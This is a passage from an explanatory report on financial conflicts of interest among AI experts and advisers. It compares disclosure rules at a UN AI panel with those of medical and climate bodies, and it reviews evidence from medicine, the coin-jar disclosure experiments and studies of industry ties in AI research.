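| UN panel on AI | Conflicts of interest, at nomination and afterwards | Nobody named in the resolution | Not in the July 2026 report |
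| European Medicines Agency | An individual declaration | The agency | Yes, in a searchable database |
| World Health Organization | Interests relevant to the work | The organisation | Yes, before meetings and reports |
| UN climate panel | An individual declaration | A standing committee | No |

The medicines agency's database suits its work especially well. Its committees usually judge one product from one company, so anyone can look up whether an expert has an interest in that company or a competitor. The agency also distinguishes direct interests, such as a job or shares, from indirect ones, such as a grant to the expert's institution, and restricts experts accordingly. This distinction is missing from much of the argument about the AI panel.

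The AI panel writes about a whole industry, so a recusal rule would keep a Google DeepMind employee out of nearly all its work. The co-founder of a company that sells AI for African languages would only have to avoid drafting passages such as one on whether governments should pay for these systems, which the other 39 members could write. Balanced author teams are more practical for employees of the large developers. Two people without company ties and one from a lab could draft the section on frontier models, and the report could name all three.

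The main advantage of the World Health Organization's approach is that experts' interests come out before a meeting, when the organisers can still move an expert to another topic. Once a report is published, they can only explain the interests. Similarly, California's legislators heard from Dan Hendrycks in July 2024 before they could read about his shares in Gray Swan.

Confidential review, as at the climate panel, has the advantage that someone with a duty to read the forms reads them, while a public database can go unread for years. Experts may also tell a committee things they would not put on a website, such as talks about a job. But outsiders have to trust the committee, which would be hard to ask after a newspaper had reported the panel's ties to donors. The climate panel had no formal conflict policy for its first two decades and adopted one in 2011 after an outside review. The AI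 panel was only months old when it published its report, which excuses some of the gaps, but it could have followed these examples.

The usual objection to full publication is privacy, because some of the panel's members live in places where a published list of assets could attract criminals or hostile officials. This is a good reason to withhold exact sums. It is a much weaker reason to publish nothing, since members could name each company, describe the tie and give a broad range of value, as US universities do for some researchers on federal health grants, and show the exact figures to a committee. The fear of driving away experts is also less persuasive for a panel that had about 65 applicants per seat.

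Oweke and the Umeå group differ on who should manage conflicts of interest. In Oweke's account, the co-chairs and vice-chairs are responsible for the panel's procedures, which would presumably include such conflicts. Tucker and colleagues assign the task to the member states and the UN secretariat. The General Assembly can reconsider the panel's terms in 2027, when it reviews the wider agreement on digital technology that led to the panel. Until then, the resolution doesn't prevent panel members from publishing their own declarations.

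## Whether financial ties change conclusions, and whether disclosure helps

People who ask experts to disclose their interests usually assume that financial ties can change an expert's conclusions and that audiences judge advice better when they know about those ties. Researchers have tested both assumptions, but mostly in medicine and in laboratory experiments. In AI, they have mainly counted ties, which cannot show whether anyone's conclusions changed.

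### How common ties are

The 2025 study of language technology papers by Bosten and Kleinberg measures industry ties, not their effect on conclusions. Overall, 27.65% of the papers had an industry-affiliated author. The share stayed below a quarter from 2002 to 2018, peaked at 36% in 2022 and was still above a third in 2024. It was 35% at EMNLP, one of the field's leading conferences, and 18% at workshops. The overall figure includes 1,574 papers whose authors all worked in industry. Excluding them lowers it to about 25%, which is a better measure of academics' ties but still doesn't distinguish a professor who works half the week at Google from a student who listed a summer internship there.

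Hagendorff and Meding also searched the text of 10,772 papers from three large machine-learning conferences, held from 2015 to 2019, and found an explicit conflict-of-interest statement in only three papers. That count understates how often authors disclosed help from companies, because between 15% and 20% of the purely academic papers mentioned a company in their acknowledgments. But authors use acknowledgments to thank a company for a grant or computing time, and would seldom mention their shares there.

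Papers show only the financial ties that authors chose to disclose. For *The Grey Hoodie Project*, Abdalla and Abdalla (2021) instead searched the websites and CVs of 267 computer science professors at MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Toronto for money from 14 large technology companies, including Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. This method also measures ties rather than their effect on conclusions.

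| Group | Professors | Had direct funding, where the CV gave enough information | Had direct funding, if all the unclear cases had none | Had any financial tie, where the CV gave enough information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All computer science | 267 | 77 of 149 (52%) | 29% | 125 of 148 (84%) |
| Works on AI | 135 | 48 of 83 (58%) | 36% | 75 of 85 (88%) |
| Has published on AI ethics | 49 | 19 of 33 (58%) | 39% | 32 of 33 (97%) |

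The last column counts internships and PhD fellowships at any point in a career as well as consulting, so nearly everyone qualifies. The 52% in the first row would be 73% if all the professors with unclear CVs had received company grants, and 29% if none had. Professors who had published on AI ethics had received direct funding about as often as AI professors in general, so the companies may simply have been funding AI research of every kind. Abdalla and Abdalla warn against generalising from four elite universities.

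The most thorough check on disclosure comes from a neighbouring field, social media research. In *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research*, Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues (2026) compared 295 papers from *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and related journals with public records of the authors' ties to Meta, X, Google and Microsoft. For 49% of the papers, at least one author had a tie recent enough to fall within the journal's disclosure period. Readers could find a tie in only 20% of the papers. Of the 227 papers whose authors declared no competing interests, 42% had a tie.

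Part of this gap may come from a broad definition. The most common tie was having worked on research with a company's employees, which many academics wouldn't consider an interest. But the public records also miss a great deal. Bak-Coleman and colleagues checked the CVs of academic editors and found that the public records had shown only 14% of the years in which a company had funded them. The ties were also concentrated, with a tenth of the authors accounting for 79% of all the years of company funding and collaboration.

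Nobody appears to have published a similar count of equity or consulting among academics who study AI safety, which is the main gap in the evidence. The closest is *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025), which counts generative AI papers from a group of leading companies and universities between January 2020 and March 2025. It divides credit for each paper among its authors' institutions, which gives the universities 438 papers on safety and reliability and the companies 255. The companies' share is 37%, compared with 29% for generative AI as a whole. But these figures are based on affiliations, so they too miss founders and advisers who list only their university posts.

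The gap is hard to fill because private companies rarely publish lists of their shareholders, and universities don't publish most of the disclosure forms that professors submit. Someone could assemble a list of founders from company websites, but it would miss most consultants and most advisers who hold a quarter of a percent of a company. Declarations on prominent policy papers are a poor substitute. The 2024 *Science* article has 25 authors, seven of whom declared a company role, but such articles are signed by famous researchers, whom companies also want to recruit. So it is unclear whether arrangements like Zico Kolter's or Dawn Song's are typical of the field or rare.

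### What medicine has measured

Medical researchers have studied bias directly for decades. *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science* explains that most reports of clinical trials declare who paid, and that trials in the same area are often similar enough to compare. A researcher can sort the trials by funder and count how often each group favours the product.

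The best-known summary is *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017), a review for Cochrane, an organisation that pools medical evidence. It covers 75 papers, which together compared more than 8,000 trials. According to its abstract, manufacturer-sponsored studies reported favourable efficacy results 1.27 times as often as other studies. At that ratio, if 60% of independent studies favoured a drug, about 76% of sponsored ones would. The conclusions also matched the results less often in sponsored studies (a ratio of 0.83, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.70 to 0.98), though only six papers had examined this.

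Lundh and colleagues concluded that standard measures of trial quality could not explain the difference. This makes sense if the bias enters through decisions that those measures don't detect. For example, a company might test its drug against too low a dose of a rival's drug, or leave a disappointing trial unpublished.

The 1.27 figure describes how often results were favourable, not how inflated they were. Nineteen papers had compared the size of the effects, but Global Family Doctor's *Industry sponsorship influences research outcomes* notes that the reviewers could not pool them, because the papers reported their data differently and their results disagreed. Companies may also be good at predicting which drugs will work and pay mainly for those trials, which would explain some of the difference. The same doubt applies to *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical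 Trials, 2019-2022*, in which results favoured the sponsor in 92% of trials with only industry funding and 80% of trials with mixed funding. That comparison also lacks a group of fully independent trials.

Industry-funded studies do not always report larger benefits. *Nonindustry-Sponsored Preclinical Studies on Statins Yield Greater Efficacy Estimates Than Industry-Sponsored Studies* compared animal studies of statins, which lower cholesterol, and found larger benefits in those that industry had not funded. One possible reason is that a company wants to know whether a drug will fail before it spends far more on human trials. The industry-sponsored papers still drew favourable conclusions more often (18 of 19, against 21 of 28), although a difference that size could be chance.

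All these studies concern who paid for the research. In AI safety, the question is usually whether professors' own income or shares affect the side they take in a public argument. *Conflict-of-Interest in the Debate over Calcium-Channel Antagonists* (Stelfox and colleagues, 1998) comes much closer to that question, because it examined a dispute among doctors over whether a common class of heart drugs was safe. According to Times Higher Education, the team took 70 articles published between March 1995 and September 1996, classified the authors as supportive, neutral or critical, and examined their finances.

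| Author's position on the drugs | Had ties to a maker of these drugs | Had ties to any drug company |
|---|---|---|
| Supportive | 96% | 100% |
| Neutral | 60% | 67% |
| Critical | 37% | 43% |

The association between ties and positions is very strong. But a tie is weak evidence of any one person's position, since more than a third of the critics had taken money from the makers of the drugs they criticised.

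### Whether the view or the tie came first

Stelfox and colleagues could not tell whether money changed the authors' opinions. If a drug's manufacturers hired as speakers and consultants 96 of 100 doctors who already considered it safe and 37 of 100 who already considered it dangerous, they would produce the percentages in the table without changing anyone's mind. Companies have reasons to choose people who agree with them, and people prefer to work for companies whose products they believe in. This selection problem is probably worse in AI safety than in medicine, because many AI safety researchers had firm public views before anyone offered them money.

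Dan Hendrycks, for example, was warning about AI before Gray Swan launched, and Stuart Russell was doing so before Elon Musk's lawyers hired him. A stake or a fee could still affect a researcher's conclusions later. If new evidence would persuade an unpaid researcher to change position, one with shares might find reasons not to, and outsiders would see only someone who had held the same view for ten years.

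Researchers could partly separate the two explanations by comparing scientists' publications before and after they take up an industry affiliation, as Bosten and Kleinberg suggest. In an invented example, 60% of a group of AI researchers oppose strict regulation before they start consulting for labs, and 70% oppose it afterwards. In a second group, who turned down similar offers, the share rises from 40% to 45% over the same years. The groups end up 25 points apart, but they were already 20 points apart at the start, so at most about 5 points of the final gap would be due to the consulting. Nobody appears to have done this for AI safety, and it would be difficult without a list of who consults for whom.

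Selection can distort a debate even if nobody changes their mind. The essay *Philosophy's Alignment Problem*, written in response to a 2026 campaign for disclosure in philosophy, points out that a company can fund sincere people whose work happens to suit it. The literature may then be lopsided even if every article is sound. Bak-Coleman and colleagues found a pattern that would fit this, with industry ties unusually common in research on why users share misinformation and unusually rare in research on platform dynamics. They do not claim to have shown that funding caused the pattern. Experiments on sharing may attract people who collaborate with platforms for other reasons.

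Research with industry ties also gets more attention. In the same study, it had about twice the impact of independent work in citations, news stories and policy documents. In AI, *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) found that 12% of industry-funded papers from 2018 to 2022 were highly cited, compared with 4% of papers with other funding and 2% of papers with none. These figures measure influence, not bias, and the funded papers may have been better because their authors could afford more computing power.

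The medical results are also hard to apply to AI safety because it is less clear which findings count as favourable. A drug company wants its drug to look good, so a reviewer knows which result to call favourable. In AI safety, a professor with shares in a lab and one with shares in a safety-tool company may benefit from opposite findings. Kirkham (2022), in *Industrial Limitations on Academic Freedom in Computer Science*, recommends helping academics to found their own startups because it would make them less dependent on the large technology companies. It could well do so, but it would also give them an interest in their startups' success.

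Financial ties probably have some effect on AI safety research too, because the medical evidence is strong and it would be surprising if ties that affect doctors had no effect on computer scientists. But the medical evidence is not a basis for estimating the size of that effect, or for concluding that a particular professor's stake changed a particular opinion.

### The coin-jar experiment

Disclosure, the standard remedy, can backfire. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore asked volunteers to estimate the value of the coins in several jars. The estimators saw each jar only briefly and from a distance, but each received a suggested value from an adviser who had a much better look. Estimators earned more for accurate guesses. Some advisers also earned more when their estimator guessed accurately, but others earned more the higher the estimator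 guessed, which gave them a conflict of interest. The experimenters told only some of the estimators about this incentive, and the advisers knew whether theirs had been told.

Advisers with no conflict of interest suggested about $16.50 on average. Those with a conflict suggested about $20 when the estimators did not know about it, and about $24 when they did. Estimators who knew about the conflict discounted the advice more, guessing about $6 below it rather than about $3. But the advice was $4 higher and the discount only about $3 larger, so the informed estimators guessed higher, at about $18 compared with $17. They also earned less than the uninformed estimators, while their advisers earned more.

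There are two likely reasons why the advisers exaggerated more. First, an adviser who expects the listener to discount the advice can exaggerate to compensate. Second, as Hagendorff and Meding summarize this research, experts who have disclosed a conflict may feel less guilty about giving slanted advice because the listener has been warned.

The estimators knew which way the advice was biased but not by how much, which made it hard to correct for. People also find it hard to ignore a suggested number, even when they know it is unreliable. Disclosure can even increase some listeners' trust, because they take the admission as a sign of honesty.

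The same three psychologists obtained similar results with house prices in *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (2011). Sunita Sah, Loewenstein and Cain showed in *The Burden of Disclosure* (2013) that people sometimes follow advice more after the adviser admits a conflict, although they trust it less, because refusing would look like an accusation. The pressure eased when a third party disclosed the conflict or when people could decide in private. In *Nothing to Declare* (2014), Sah and Loewenstein let advisers choose whether to have a conflict. Those who would have to disclose it were more likely to avoid it. This result is the most encouraging for universities, since a professor can decline an advisory grant of shares.

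Unlike legislators, the volunteers in the coin-guessing experiment each had one adviser, whom they would never meet again, and no way to check the advice. A state senator can ask a second expert who dislikes the first, and a professor who exaggerates in public may suffer for it for years. A reader of a journal article also doesn't have to worry about offending its author. But the experiment is realistic in one troubling respect. A politician without technical training who asks how dangerous a model is knows much less about it than the expert does, just as the volunteers saw the jar only from a distance while their advisers had held it.

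These results support designing disclosure carefully rather than abandoning it, because the estimators who were told nothing still received inflated advice. Disclosure also helps researchers estimate bias across a whole field, a benefit the experiments could not measure. The Cochrane reviewers could estimate bias in medicine only because thousands of trial reports named their funders, and AI research has no comparable record.

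### Disclosure in AI research

Some recent AI papers disclose more than job titles. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) recommends, among other things, specifications for red teaming and protocols for auditing AI companies. Its disclosure statement lists these recommendations and says that they match what the security company Irregular sells and could expand its market. Two of the people involved, Dan Lahav and Omer Nevo, co-founded Irregular and hold equity in it. The statement includes a similar warning about a second company, Watertight AI. Because the statement lists the recommendations concerned, readers can tell which parts of the paper to read most sceptically.

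Other AI researchers have changed what they count as an interest. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), which scores AI companies on their openness, discloses interests author by author, using a deliberately broad definition. A reporting checklist in *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026) covers shares in any company with an interest in language models, free computing time, and relatives who work for such companies. Authors must report a tie even if they think it did not affect their work. Unlike under the UN panel's rule, the person with the interest does not decide whether it is relevant. One author reported a job at a bank, and another reported that a Swiss public grant had paid about $70 for access to the models.

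These authors are still exceptions. Bosten and Kleinberg observe that the main language technology conferences require no conflict-of-interest statement, although the same researchers must provide one when they publish in journals. They propose adding a checkbox at submission. In July 2026, O'Connor and Callender asked philosophy journals to require authors to disclose industry ties (*Time for Philosophy's COI Policies to Grow Up*). They say these ties are now especially common with companies that make AI products. Cailin O'Connor, who also co-wrote the social media study, told *Science* that there had been "much, much more connection" between philosophy and industry in the last five years (UC Irvine, *Philosophers call for their journals to require conflict of interest disclosures*, 2026).

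Abdalla and Abdalla think disclosure is too weak. They compare large technology companies with the tobacco industry and favour ending or sharply reducing financial relationships between researchers and companies, which one medical ethicist calls sequestration. They concede that technology, unlike tobacco, has probably done more good than harm, and that critics often cannot study a company's systems without its permission. To solve the second problem, they propose a law that would force companies to give unaffiliated academics access. Without such a law, strict separation would leave only the companies' own staff able to examine the newest models for safety.

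*Philosophy's Alignment Problem* raises the opposite worry. Its author supports disclosure, partly because readers can't see which objections a philosopher decided to skip, but fears that colleagues hostile to AI would use the declarations to identify and punish dissenters. The essay also argues that AI ethicists have a career interest in finding fault with AI, since journals prefer critical papers and funders pay for research on problems. This is a fair point, and no declaration form covers that interest. The essay ends by disclosing funding from a research consortium and the John Templeton Foundation.

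### *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* and the reply that motives prove nothing

*Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, by Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), is the broadest attempt to document industry influence on AI rules. Regulatory capture means that an industry steers the rules or the regulators towards its own benefit and away from the public's. The team listed 27 ways this can happen, such as lobbying, private meetings, funding research, and officials owning part of a company they regulate. They found 249 instances in 100 news articles, 25 from a collection that experts had put together and 75 from Reuters.

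Two people read each article separately. They chose exactly the same labels for 21 articles, shared some labels for 44, and had none in common for the other 35. They then carefully discussed the differences and dropped any label they could not agree on, so another team might well have arrived at a number other than 249. The choice of articles also mattered, since lobbying appeared in 40% of the experts' articles but only 3% of the Reuters ones.

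The study measures what journalists reported. Birhane and colleagues say it does not show how much capture occurs or whether any of these tactics changed a law. It also has little to do with professors' shares. In four cases a public official held a stake in a company while in office, but an academic's undisclosed equity would appear in the data only if a reporter had already found it. The study is therefore weak support for any claim about academics. Birhane and colleagues' main practical request, which does not depend on the number of cases, is for declarations of conflicts of interest in rule-making, and at major conferences and journals that publish work on AI's effects on society. One of them, Roel Dobbe, repeated the request in Trinity College Dublin's *Big AI’s control of narrative and regulation poses significant threat*.

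The team also recorded the arguments that accompanied these tactics. The most common, in 16 of the 100 articles, was that regulation stifles innovation. The team describes such arguments as narratives used to justify capture. A critic can object that some regulation does stifle innovation, and that whether a particular bill would do so depends on the bill. Listing the claim as an industry narrative may make readers suspicious of it, but doesn't show that it is false. Both sides of the SB 1047 debate raised similar suspicions by pointing to financial ties, opponents to Hendrycks's shares and supporters to Fei-Fei Li's investors. Ahmed's report on the UN panel's ties to donors doesn't show whether the panel's findings are correct, because they could be correct whoever funded its members' institutes.

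*Philosophy's Alignment Problem* states that industry funding doesn't make a sound argument unsound. But an expert's financial interest does matter when the audience has to rely on the expert's word, as it often does. Suppose a legislator thinks there is a 50% chance that a bill would badly hurt startups. An independent expert would call the bill harmful 80% of the time if it is and 20% of the time if it isn't, so this expert's warning should raise the legislator's estimate to 80%. An expert who would lose money under the bill might call it harmful 90% of the time if it is and 60% of the time if it isn't, so the same warning should raise the estimate only to 60% (0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.6)).

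The expert's financial interest makes the warning much weaker, but the legislator's estimate still goes up. The shares could not turn the warning into evidence that the bill is harmless. If the same expert called the bill harmless, against their own interest, the legislator should lower the estimate to 20%, as for an independent expert. The legislator doesn't need this arithmetic for a claim they can check, such as Li's description of SB 1047's kill-switch clause.
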